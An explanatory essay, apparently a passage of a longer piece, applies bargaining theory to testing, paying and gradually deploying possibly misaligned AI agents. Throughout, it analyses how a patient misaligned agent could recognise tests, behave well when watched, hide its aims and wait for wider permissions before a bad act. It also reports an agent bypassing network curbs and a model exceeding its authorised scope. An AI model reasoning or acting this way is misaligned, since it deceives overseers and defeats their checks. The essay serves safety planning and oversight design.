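| Chance that the agent is impatient | Share the company demands first | Company's expected share | Average share if both sides knew the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 34% | 40% |
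| 25% | 70% | 45% | 49% |
| 50% | 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 75% | 87% | 82% | 77% |

If the company thinks the agent is equally likely to be patient or impatient, it demands 80%. An impatient agent accepts the remaining 20%, because 20% now is worth as much to it as 39% one period later. A patient agent refuses and proposes to keep 39%, which the company accepts. The company learns the agent's type from that refusal, without running a test.

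If the agent is equally likely to be patient or impatient, learning its type beforehand would leave the company worse off. The company would average 63% of the gain if it knew the type, but it can get 68% without knowing by making the larger demand. A patient agent could keep 66% if the company knew it was patient, but when the company is unsure, the agent has to settle for 39% to show that it isn't impatient. Knowing the type would help a company that always made the offer both types accept, since that offer gets it only 34%, which is 28 percentage points less than the 63% average. Even that company should never pay more than 28% of the gain to find out.

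With these discount factors, the value of knowing the agent's type peaks at about 10% of the gain, when the chance of impatience is near 17%, and is zero once that chance is above about 32%. A company should therefore consider making an offer before it pays for a long study of the agent's patience.

These results depend on assumptions about what the company infers from unexpected behaviour. For example, if the agent makes a counteroffer that only a patient agent would prefer to the company's offer, the company concludes that the agent is patient. Without such assumptions, the model has many equilibria. *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) found that a tiny chance of meeting a stubborn bargainer is enough to single out one equilibrium, in which the two sides reach agreement with almost no delay. But the result depends on which kinds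 of stubborn behaviour the model allows, and nobody knows which kinds an AI agent might show.

### Investigating before making an offer

Li adds the option to investigate. Whenever it is the company's turn to make an offer, the company can instead wait and receive a signal about the agent's type. Both sides see the signal, and the only drawback is the delay.

Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time. If the chance that the agent is impatient is 15%, waiting one period for the signal raises the company's expected share from 34% to 39%. At 5%, waiting lowers the share slightly, and at 50%, it lowers the share from 68% to 55%. The 5% case fits Li's general result that the uninformed side doesn't investigate when it is nearly sure of the type. In this example, the company also shouldn't investigate in the 50% case, because it loses less by learning the type from an offer than by waiting for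 the signal.

Li also proves that a company that investigates should do so only before its first offer. If only one type would refuse an offer, a refusal reveals the type. If both types would refuse, the company learns nothing from the refusal, so it should already have done any worthwhile investigation before making the offer. This result may not hold with more than two types, because a low offer could first identify the very impatient agents and the company could then investigate the rest.

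### Delay as a signal

In Rubinstein's model, each side must reply within one period. Anat Admati and Motty Perry let the informed side choose how long to wait, so it can delay to show that it is patient.

Suppose the company would give 9% of the gain to an agent it knows is impatient and 66% to one it knows is patient. If two periods of silence were enough to convince the company that an agent is patient, an impatient agent with a δ of 0.5 would stay silent, since getting 66% two periods later is worth about 16% to it now. With a wait of three periods, the 66% is worth only 8% now, so the impatient agent would rather take its 9% immediately. Three periods of silence therefore prove that an agent is patient. A patient agent is willing to wait that long because the 66% is still worth 56% to it.

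Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1992) extends this to cases where both sides have private information. His earlier *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* found that bargainers who expect to gain more from a deal are more impatient and settle sooner, and that losses grow as each side becomes less sure what the other wants. If this applies to AI agents, those that accept an offer quickly will tend to have poor alternatives, and those that hold out may be more dangerous.

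A company could leave an offer open for a month and record when the agent accepts it. But an aligned agent has nothing to reveal, so it will stay silent, just like a misaligned agent that is holding out. Silence is also informative only if the agent loses something by waiting. A copy that doesn't remember the offer, or that discounts future rewards by the task rather than by the day, may lose nothing over a month.

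### The price of a confession

Suppose a misaligned agent expects that, if it stays hidden, it will have an even chance of gaining 100 in 12 months. It should reveal itself today for any payment above

100 × 0.5 × δ¹²,

where δ is now monthly. This is the earlier rule for when an agent will wait, solved for the size of the immediate gain. An agent with a δ of 0.8 would ask for about 3, one with a δ of 0.95 for 27, and one with a δ of 0.99 for 44.

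In the running example, the chance of misalignment is 10% and a bad act loses the company 400. Suppose a misaligned agent is equally likely to have each of these three discount factors. Suppose also that payments are in the same units as the company's payoffs, that the agent trusts the company to pay, and that aligned agents never claim to be misaligned.

| Payment offered today | Agents that accept | Value of the offer | Chance of misalignment after a refusal |
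|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | δ of 0.8 | 13.2 | 6.9% |
| 28 | δ of 0.8 or 0.95 | 24.8 | 3.6% |
| 45 | All three | 35.5 | 0% |

The company should offer 45. It pays only when an agent confesses, and it loses so much by missing a misaligned agent that there is little point in offering less. At that amount, the offer is nearly as good as a perfect test, which would be worth 40. This is the best case, and most of the assumptions behind it are doubtful.

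### Offers that improve if the agent waits

If the company starts with an offer of 4 and the agent refuses, the company will want to offer more. An impatient agent that foresees this may refuse the first offer too. If it expects an offer of 45 next month, the least it will accept today is about 36. That minimum rises to about 42.7 if it expects the better offer in a week, and to about 44.7 if it expects it tomorrow.

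Ronald Coase described the same problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. Customers who expect the price to fall will wait, so a seller who can cut the price quickly has to charge a low price from the start. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved a version of Coase's conjecture in 1986. When a company buys a confession, the price rises instead of falling and quickly approaches what the most patient agent would ask.

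The company can avoid this by committing to make only one offer. Commitment helps little in the running example, because the best single offer is 45 anyway. A final offer of 4 would be better only if about 90% of misaligned agents were impatient enough to accept it. Commitment becomes more valuable when patient agents ask for sums close to what their confessions are worth.

The same reasoning applies to tests that tempt the agent with a small gain. If the company usually follows a small temptation with a larger one, even an impatient agent may learn to pass up the first. The company should therefore vary the order of the temptations or start with a large one.

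### Agents that refuse every offer

An agent may refuse an offer because it would accept only a better one, or because it wants the company to think so. Abreu and Gul, in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study bargainers who might be obstinate, meaning that they always make the same demand and never accept less. An ordinary bargainer can gain by imitating an obstinate one. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in and both lose from the delay.

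Suppose the company and the agent each demand 60% of the gain, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. Each period of delay reduces the gain's value by 10% for the company and 5% for the agent. Each side must give in at a rate that makes waiting just worthwhile for the other. The agent therefore gives in at a rate of 20% per period and the company at 10%, so the agent builds a reputation for obstinacy twice as fast. To make up for this, the company has to give in immediately about 78% of the time. If it doesn't, the standoff can last up to 15 periods.

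Abreu and Gul find that the outcome hardly depends on who may make offers and when, as long as both sides can make them often. Redesigning the procedure would therefore do little to offset an agent's advantage in patience. A company would do better to become the obstinate side itself, for example by publishing a fixed payment that its own negotiators can't change.

A bargainer's opening demand doesn't settle whether they are bluffing. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2020) lets stubborn bargainers choose their demands and finds no equilibrium in which those choices fully separate them from ordinary bargainers. So if an agent refuses an offer of 45 in testing, that is weak evidence that its true price is above 45, and weaker still if aligned agents also refuse.

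### Proposals to pay misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making real offers of this kind to early schemers. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically, and an early one has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future and expects more capable models to replace it. It has little to gain from staying hidden unless its successors happen to share its goals, so a modest payment might be enough to get it to reveal itself.

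The company would give money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes or reveal the signals it uses to collude with other copies of itself. The foundation's trustees would let it spend the money on anything legal and reasonably safe. Because the AI might forget the deal, or not know about it in other conversations, the company would also train it on documents describing the deal.

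Negotiating exposes the agent more than the company. By default, the agent forgets the conversation while the company keeps a record, so an agent that asks about the company's offer may reveal that it is misaligned and get nothing in return. Redwood Research suggests that the company promise to compensate a model for revealing its misalignment during negotiations. The company could also ask every agent, aligned or not, to discuss terms as if it were misaligned, so that taking part doesn't show that an agent is misaligned.

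### Holding the payment in escrow

The company often can't tell immediately whether the agent has kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research expects most of the money to be invested in escrow until better tools can check the AI's past conduct. It notes that this won't work for an AI that strongly prefers to use resources now.

Suppose the company pays the agent in the earlier example 24 months from now instead of today. The agent with a monthly δ of 0.99 would ask for about 56, the one with 0.95 for about 93, and the one with 0.8 for about 728. The least patient agent was the cheapest to satisfy with immediate payment, but it is by far the most expensive with a long escrow.

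If the payment instead arrives in 12 months, when the agent expects its own opportunity, every agent asks for just over 50. Discounting reduces the payment and the opportunity by the same proportion, so the company doesn't need to know δ. It could also offer a choice between 4 now and 51 in 12 months. The agent with a δ of 0.8 would take the 4 and the others would wait for the 51, so the company would learn something about the agent's patience as well as its misalignment. The average payment would be about 35 instead of 45. Since the company pays only the one agent in ten that is misaligned, this saves about 1 in expectation.

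The difficulty is knowing when the agent expects its opportunity. If the three agents expect one in six months and the company pays in 12 months, they ask for about 53, 68 and 191.

Escrow has another advantage if the agent cares about the world and fears replacement. The foundation can still spend the money on the agent's behalf after the company replaces the agent, but the agent can commit the bad act only while it is still running. With a 5% monthly chance of replacement, staying hidden for 12 months is worth about 54% as much to the agent, so the payment needed in 12 months falls from 50 to 27.

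### Risk aversion and trust

An agent that thinks the company may not pay will ask for more. The most patient agent's price today rises from 44 to 89 if it puts the chance of payment at 50%, and to 222 if it puts it at 20%. In principle, the company should still pay, since it avoids a loss of 400. However, Redwood Research points out that a very large offer may make the promise less believable.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer smaller, safer payments. In its main example, an AI gets a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w) from wealth of w dollars, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it enormous wealth and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. It prefers payment if

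0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires x to be about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the resources of the universe.

The price depends heavily on how much the AI trusts that it will be paid. By the same formula, the price falls to about $179 if the AI thinks the chance of payment is 60%, and to $81 if it thinks the chance is 90%. If the AI thinks payment is less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum is enough.

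The payment needed also depends on the AI's patience. Forethought calculates that the $394 would have to be about $633 if the AI received it five years later and discounted future payments at 10% a year. With a monthly discount factor δ of 0.95, the formula gives about $8,500, and with a δ of 0.8, about $257 million. A small payment due years later can therefore buy cooperation only from an AI that is both risk-averse and fairly patient.

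Forethought considers it promising to train AIs to be risk-averse about money, but doesn't show that this works. Too much risk aversion could backfire, since an AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a less certain $394. The training might also change an AI's character in other ways, for better or worse.

An AI has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is a test, because developers control almost everything it sees and often put AIs in invented situations to see what they will do. Forethought and Redwood Research both recommend earning AIs' trust by building a record of real payments. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal for formal honesty policies, under which companies would mark true statements with a special tag and compensate AIs they had deceived for a safety evaluation. But a developer that promises never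 to use fake offers has to give up some of its tests, and AIs have little reason to trust the promise if the developer makes exceptions whenever convenient.

### False confessions

Aligned agents might also claim to be misaligned. Redwood Research lists several ways this could happen. A model might agree to a deal for no particular reason, or because its training data described such deals. A broadly aligned model might have a persona that considers it unjust not to pay AIs.

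In the running example, when an aligned agent confesses falsely, the company loses a release worth 100 and also pays the agent 45. If 5% of aligned agents confess falsely, the value of the offer falls from 35.5 to about 29. If more than about 27% do, the company is better off not making the offer.

Forethought argues that paying an aligned AI costs little, because the AI would probably spend the money on things people value. That is reasonable for the payment itself, but it leaves out what the company loses by not releasing the AI. An aligned AI might even falsely confess to being misaligned so that it can give the money to charity, without realizing how much the confession would cost the company.

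One remedy is to pay only for evidence, such as revealing a hidden flaw the agent planted or doing a task it had pretended it couldn't do. An aligned agent would find such evidence harder to produce. However, a misaligned agent that has only been waiting may also have nothing to show, and a patient one is more likely to have done nothing yet.

Most misaligned agents may not respond to the offer. Suppose only 10% of them believe it and want what it provides, and 1% of aligned agents confess falsely. The offer is worth about 2.2 in this case, so it could still be worthwhile if making it takes few resources. But if nobody confesses, the chance of misalignment falls only from 10% to 9.2%, so the company would need nearly as many tests as before.

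### Whether payment rewards misalignment

Paying for evidence of scheming may give an agent a reason to scheme. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence could decide to misbehave, keep the records and sell them. The company would also be paying for conduct it normally trains its models to avoid.

The terms of the offer can reduce this problem. A single fixed payment gives the agent no reason to collect more evidence, and a cut-off date can exclude anything it does after learning of the offer. Forethought suggests paying the agent a regular wage as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious, so it risks losing future income if it misbehaves. A wage reveals the agent's type less directly than a payment for confessing, though the company may learn something from how the agent wants to spend the money.

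None of these terms fully addresses threats. An agent that learns that dangerous AIs get better offers has a reason to seem dangerous. A fixed price helps here too, because the agent can't raise it by exaggerating what it could do.

The agent could also use the money against the company. Forethought replies that the sums would be small and that capable AIs will already have much more power through their ordinary work. It compares the payments to a dictator's gifts of wine to generals who already command troops. The comparison is fair for wages of a few cents a day, but less so for the $3.94 million Forethought calculates for an AI only slightly averse to risk.

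Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer, thinks even a deal that goes as planned could be bad for the AI, because confessing gives its developers a reason to modify it or hold it back. An agent should add that loss to what it asks for. In the running example, the most patient agent asks for 94 instead of 44 if it values the loss at 50.

### An offer to Claude 3 Opus

Researchers have made at least one real offer of this kind. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an older model, the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. They wanted to know whether this would stop the model from lying to them. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000.

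Offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment therefore suggests that giving models an open way to disagree can reveal hidden objections, but not that models will disclose information about themselves in exchange for payment. It also tested a model that objected to particular tasks, which is very different from a patient agent hiding a long-term plan.

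A further experiment could vary the size and date of the payment offered for confessing to models that researchers have trained to hide something. If larger and earlier payments produced more true confessions, the researchers could estimate the price and the discount factor. They would also need to make the same offers to models with nothing to hide, to measure how often those models confess falsely.

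### Letting the agent choose its test

A company can also use tests as offers by letting the agent choose among them. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies a regulator that must approve or reject proposals such as new drugs. Each applicant has a private estimate of the chance that its proposal doesn't work. The regulator offers a menu of tests, each with a pass mark, a fee and a reward for passing, and applicants reveal their estimates by what they choose.

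As an illustration, suppose there are two tests, and the reward for passing either is 10. The lenient test costs 5.5 and passes 90% of working products and 10% of faulty ones. The strict test costs 3 and passes 60% of working products and 1% of faulty ones.

| Applicant's chance of a faulty product | Expected gain from the lenient test | Expected gain from the strict test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
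| 10% | 2.7 | 2.4 | Lenient |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.05 | Strict |
| 100% | −4.5 | −2.9 | Neither |

Confident applicants pay more for the lenient test because they expect to collect the reward, while less confident ones choose the strict test because they lose less if they fail. The regulator can then test each group about as strictly as it would if it knew their estimates.

A party that offers a menu usually gives something up, because confident applicants must get a better deal than they could get by pretending to be doubtful. Shi and colleagues show that a regulator that controls the pass marks, fees and rewards can make this loss as small as it likes. Much of the better deal comes from the easier pass mark, which also helps the regulator because more good products get approved. If the regulator can't vary the rewards, the tests' error rates determine which applicants it can tell apart.

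A company that buys agents from outside suppliers could use such a menu to learn how much the suppliers trust their own products. The menu is less useful with a misaligned agent, because Shi and colleagues assume that applicants can decide whether to take part but can't influence the result. A misaligned agent that can behave exactly like an aligned one in both tests expects to gain 3.5 from the lenient test and 3 from the strict one, the same as an agent that knows it is aligned. Both therefore choose the lenient test, and the company learns nothing from the choice. The menu can separate them only if at least one test is hard for a misaligned agent to pass on purpose.

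## When to stop testing and how fast to widen deployment

A misaligned agent that passes every test and refuses every offer may still reveal itself after release. A developer can prepare for this by giving the agent to a few customers first and widening the release if nothing goes wrong. This limited release is another test, and the agent can't dismiss it as fake because the work is real, but the agent can also do real harm during it.

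Suppose the company in the running example gives its coding agent to 5% of customers for 20 working days, then to everyone. Gains and losses are proportional to the share of customers, and each day of delay reduces the gain from those still waiting by 1%. These figures and the calculations below about the company are illustrative and don't come from a published source. If a misaligned agent is sure to commit the bad act during the pilot, the pilot's expected payoff is about 72. The expected payoff is 50 for a full release on the first day and about 74 for a perfect 20-day laboratory test.

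The pilot becomes less risky as laboratory tests lower the chance that the agent is misaligned. When that chance is 10%, the expected harm from a 5% pilot is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which equals the cost of 40 tests at 0.05 each. After 217 clean tests of an agent that doesn't react to testing, the chance is about 1.2% and the expected harm is 0.25, the cost of five tests. The company should therefore usually run its inexpensive tests first. It should move to a pilot when another test is no longer worth its cost, or when the remaining doubts concern situations it can't stage.

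### The value of being able to turn back

A pilot is useful only if the company can still withdraw the agent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Only preservation leaves both options open, so a planner who expects to learn more later should count the loss of that choice against developing now. Claude Henry similarly showed, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

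The company can also pay to make its decision more reversible. If a reliable way to shut the agent down cuts the loss from a bad act from 400 to 100, an untested release is worth 80 instead of 50. That gain of 30 exceeds the gain from the company's best batch of 207 tests. The break-even probability of misalignment rises from 20% to 50%, and perfect information is then worth only 10, so a company with a good shutdown procedure needs less testing. But a shutdown can't undo a data theft, and customers who have reorganised their work around the agent may resist losing it.

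### Models of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may lead to a disaster at an unknown date, after which some sectors can't switch back. As long as no disaster happens, the odds that one is coming fall at a constant rate.

In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors then using the technology cannot stop using it. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, finishing after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should take longer when the technology improves faster because a more capable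 technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay takes little from benefits that grow so fast.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society discovers harm only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering in the first period that a technology is harmful equals the share of users who have adopted it, so faster adoption means faster learning.

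Suppose both periods in Gans's model have the running example's payoffs, and the second counts almost as much as the first. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is best under his payoff formula up to a 33% chance of harm, because the first period shows whether to continue. (A sign error in the final threshold of his January 2024 draft would raise this limit to 50%.) If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only up to about an 11% chance of harm. At 15%, the first step should cover about 71% of users, and at 20%, half of them.

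In both models, a period without harm is evidence of lower risk because no one chooses when harm occurs. But a misaligned agent can choose when to act, so it may be causing no harm only because it expects a better opportunity later.

Developers can also read too much into a period without disasters. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning about its technology. In the worst case for the regulator, the company becomes slightly more optimistic each time no disaster happens, always just enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if she held the same belief. A tax on development may not prevent this, and the harm can be unlimited. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend letting the company work freely up to a limit, which the regulator raises only when her own evidence improves.

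*Technology Speed Limits*, a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, combines learning through use with learning through waiting. The regulator caps the scale of the technology at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. This gives her the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately learns, as long as the company is at least as keen to expand as she is. A company that goes slower than the cap must have a reason for caution, and the regulator benefits from that caution too. If the number of possible scales is finite, no other rule both gives her this guarantee and never leaves her wanting to abandon it later.

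In these two papers, the company is the untrustworthy party, and the technology doesn't react to the cap. An AI agent might react to it, so the cap should also depend on how long the agent would wait for it to rise.

### How growing stakes interact with patience

Suppose the release grows by a factor *g* at each stage, and the agent's gain from a bad act grows with it. The agent gets only one bad act, because the company then withdraws it. If a bad act now is worth 1 to the agent, one at the next stage is worth δg today. If good behaviour in the meantime costs the agent nothing, it waits when

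δg ≥ 1.

If the release doubles at each stage, only agents whose discount factor per stage (δ) is below 0.5 act early. If it grows by 5% per stage, all agents with a δ below 0.952 do. Longer stages lower δ, so more agents act early at the same growth rate per stage. For an agent that fears replacement, δ should be multiplied by its chance of surviving each stage.

An agent that dislikes ordinary work is easier to get to misbehave early. Suppose, as before, that a bad act gives it *R* and a good action gives it −1, and that both payoffs grow with the release. It then delays the bad act only if δg is at least (R + 1)/R. This is the same rule as for random deployment dates, except that the stakes grow instead of the chance of deployment. If R is 9 and the release grows by less than 11% a stage, even a perfectly patient agent won't wait.

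Widening deployment steadily is better than running a long pilot followed by a sudden full release. The 20-day pilot at 5% draws out agents with a daily δ below about 0.86. Growing steadily from 5% to 100% over the same 20 days, at about 16% a day, draws out the same agents, because they face the same choice between a small opportunity now and a large one in 20 days. But steady growth reaches more customers sooner, which raises the value of an aligned agent from 83 to 87.

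The table compares several schedules for the running example, again assuming that δ is spread evenly from 0.8 to 1 among misaligned agents and that they lose nothing by behaving well.

| Share of customers on the first day | Daily growth | Days to full release | Misaligned agents that act on the first day | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0 | All | 50 |
| 0.8% | Doubles | 7 | None | 45 |
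| 38% | 5% | 20 | 76% | 63 |
| 9% | 5% | 50 | 76% | 54 |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 76% | 33 |

The release that doubles daily starts very small, but every misaligned agent waits for the full release, so the company loses a week of sales and learns nothing. With 5% growth, the company does best by starting with more than a third of its customers. A smaller start reduces the harm from agents that act on the first day but makes the release much slower.

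In every schedule with 5% growth, 24% of misaligned agents wait and then cause the full loss. If that loss were 4,000 instead of 400, the company's average loss from these agents alone would be 95, more than it could gain from aligned agents. It would then need either other evidence before any full release or a permanent limit on what the agent can do.

Like the long test, these schedules require the company to commit to them in advance. After a clean first day, the chance of misalignment is only 2.6%, so the company will want to release the agent to everyone on the second day. A cap set by a regulator could hold the company to its schedule.

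### Enemies who build trust

Sobel's economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes this kind of waiting. Someone must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the partner's reliability only by his conduct. An enemy therefore has a reason to give honest and useful service for a while, then betray the trust he has earned when the stakes are high enough.

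A good record during a limited release can make an agent more dangerous, because it justifies granting the wider permissions that a patient misaligned agent would be waiting for. If the developer widens permissions automatically after a fixed number of weeks without incident, the agent can work out when its best opportunity will come.

Joel Watson studied partnerships in which each side is unsure of the other and they choose the stakes together. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the best arrangements generally start with small stakes and raise them, and it quickly becomes clear which partners are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), partners who can revise their plan along the way still start small, but it takes longer to tell the trustworthy from the untrustworthy. A developer that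 keeps rewriting its rollout plan should likewise expect to learn more slowly which kind of agent it has.

Starting small works best when the uncertainty is about whether the agent can do the work. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) considers buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country before trusting it with a large project. The trial would probably expose a supplier that can't do the work, but an agent that can do the work and plans to misuse that ability later could pass a trial easily.

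Growing stakes can also improve behaviour. In the online experiments of *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, some pairs of players had equal stakes in every period, while others started with small stakes and raised them at different speeds. The player who had to trust the other earned more when the stakes started small. The subjects were people playing a short game, so the result doesn't show how an AI agent would respond.

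### Rivals and the developer's own impatience

A developer's patience affects its rollout as much as the agent's does. If each day of delay reduces the gain by 0.1%, the best schedule with 5% growth starts with about 5% of customers and takes 60 days, for an expected payoff of 75. At a 1% daily reduction, the best schedule starts with 38%. A company under pressure from competitors will therefore expose many more customers at the start, even if it calculates correctly.

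Competition can also make a company abandon a plan it believes in. Suppose a rival has the same choice between a full release and the 20-day schedule. Each company expects 63 if both take 20 days and 50 if both choose the full release. A company that takes 20 days while its rival rushes keeps only 40% of its gain and expects about 12. Both would rather go slowly, but neither will unless it trusts the other to do the same. If a head start raised the gain from a sound agent by another 15, rushing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

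*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that a race can become more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In the example above, a company needs to know whether its rival is keeping to a testing schedule. An outside evaluator could confirm this without revealing how good the rival's model is.

Managers will also be tempted to shorten the plan after every period without an incident, because the sales team can count the customers lost to delay each week, but nobody can point to a disaster that the delay prevented.

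### Pauses and promises in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it weakened that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the example of the two rivals, since a company without a lead loses the most by stopping alone. It also means the pledge no longer applies when competition is closest and the temptation to cut testing is strongest.

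Companies stopped some work that year, mostly after something had gone wrong. Besides its two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause of training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced this to an agent that got past network restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a less precise condition than a test result chosen in advance.

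The clearest case of testing that changed a release decision came later that month. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). These tests caught a model that misbehaved where OpenAI could see it, so they are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would catch a patient model that behaves well while observed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so withholding GPT-6.1 delayed the company's next public release by only weeks.

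Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger outside oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with evaluators from other organisations embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see whether a company keeps to its testing plan, which would help with both commitment and mistrust between rivals. But they can hold the company to the plan only if they are free to report departures from it or can block the release.

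### Bostrom's case for a brief pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the much larger decision of when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. It counts only the interests of people alive today. If such AI could extend their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the probability x that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would then be more than 40.

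Waiting may still be worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom expects this research to progress fastest just after a system becomes available, when researchers can study it directly instead of its weaker predecessors. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

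He also warns that a pause can backfire. Pausing too early may make people less willing to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful developers, or computing hardware may keep improving during the pause, making progress abrupt once it ends.

Critics object that Bostrom's starting assumptions largely determine his conclusion. His calculation mostly leaves out that people alive today also care about their children and about whether humanity has a future. It also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the AI. Others point out that medical research might extend lives without the same risk, which would make a longer wait more attractive. Bostrom presents the paper as an analysis from one moral perspective and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also finds that much lower death rates before launch would justify longer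 pauses.

His treatment of testing has a different weakness. In one version of the model, developers don't know the risk at the start, and a system with risk *r* fails each test with probability *r*. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. His seven possible starting risks, from 1% to 99%, average 50%. A single pass lowers that average to about 20%, even before any safety work. But a patient misaligned system that recognised the tests would pass them all, so its passes would leave the average at 50%. The case for a brief pause therefore depends on tests that such a system can't pass on purpose.

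### The procedure in order

A developer can combine the tools for testing, offers and staged release in seven steps. Each step has a common error that someone outside the project can check for.

1. Write down what deploying and holding back are worth, including harm to outsiders and harm that the tests themselves might do. Developers often leave out losses that they won't have to pay for. One sign is an insurer or a customer whose estimate of the possible damage is far above the developer's.

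2. Calculate the break-even probability of misalignment, then set the prior. It is easy to choose a prior that gives the answer everyone wants. Be suspicious if the estimate is just below the break-even point, or if it fell after someone calculated that point.

3. Find out whether the agent can recognise tests, and whether it can ever be sure that a task is real. The usual mistake is to count every clean test as evidence without checking this. If the agent behaves worse in the pilot than in matching tests, or better when its reasoning mentions a test, the clean record is worth less than it seems.

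4. Give the agent's patience a spread of values instead of one figure. A developer may be tempted to use the agent's answers about a user's money, which a misaligned agent could give whatever its own δ. A plan that contains a single δ, with no calculation for a more patient agent, has this fault.

5. Choose the next test by what it could reveal for its cost, including staff time and delay. Teams tend to rerun familiar benchmarks because the software is ready. If nobody can name a result, or a run of results, that would change the decision, the test isn't worth running for that purpose.

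6. Compare that test with an offer to the agent and with a first stage of release. The common error with a staged release is to expand it so quickly that a misaligned agent would rather wait. To check, divide 1 by the growth factor *g*. If most of the plausible values of δ per stage are above the result, a quiet pilot is weak evidence.

7. Write down the stopping rule before the first result arrives, and name someone outside the project who can enforce it. For the running example, it might require 217 clean tests, a first release to 38% of customers, growth of 5% a day and withdrawal after any confirmed bad act. Developers go wrong here by changing the rule once they have seen the results. The signs are amendments dated after a failed test, extra tests that continue only until the agent passes, and a public launch date that someone fixed before testing began.
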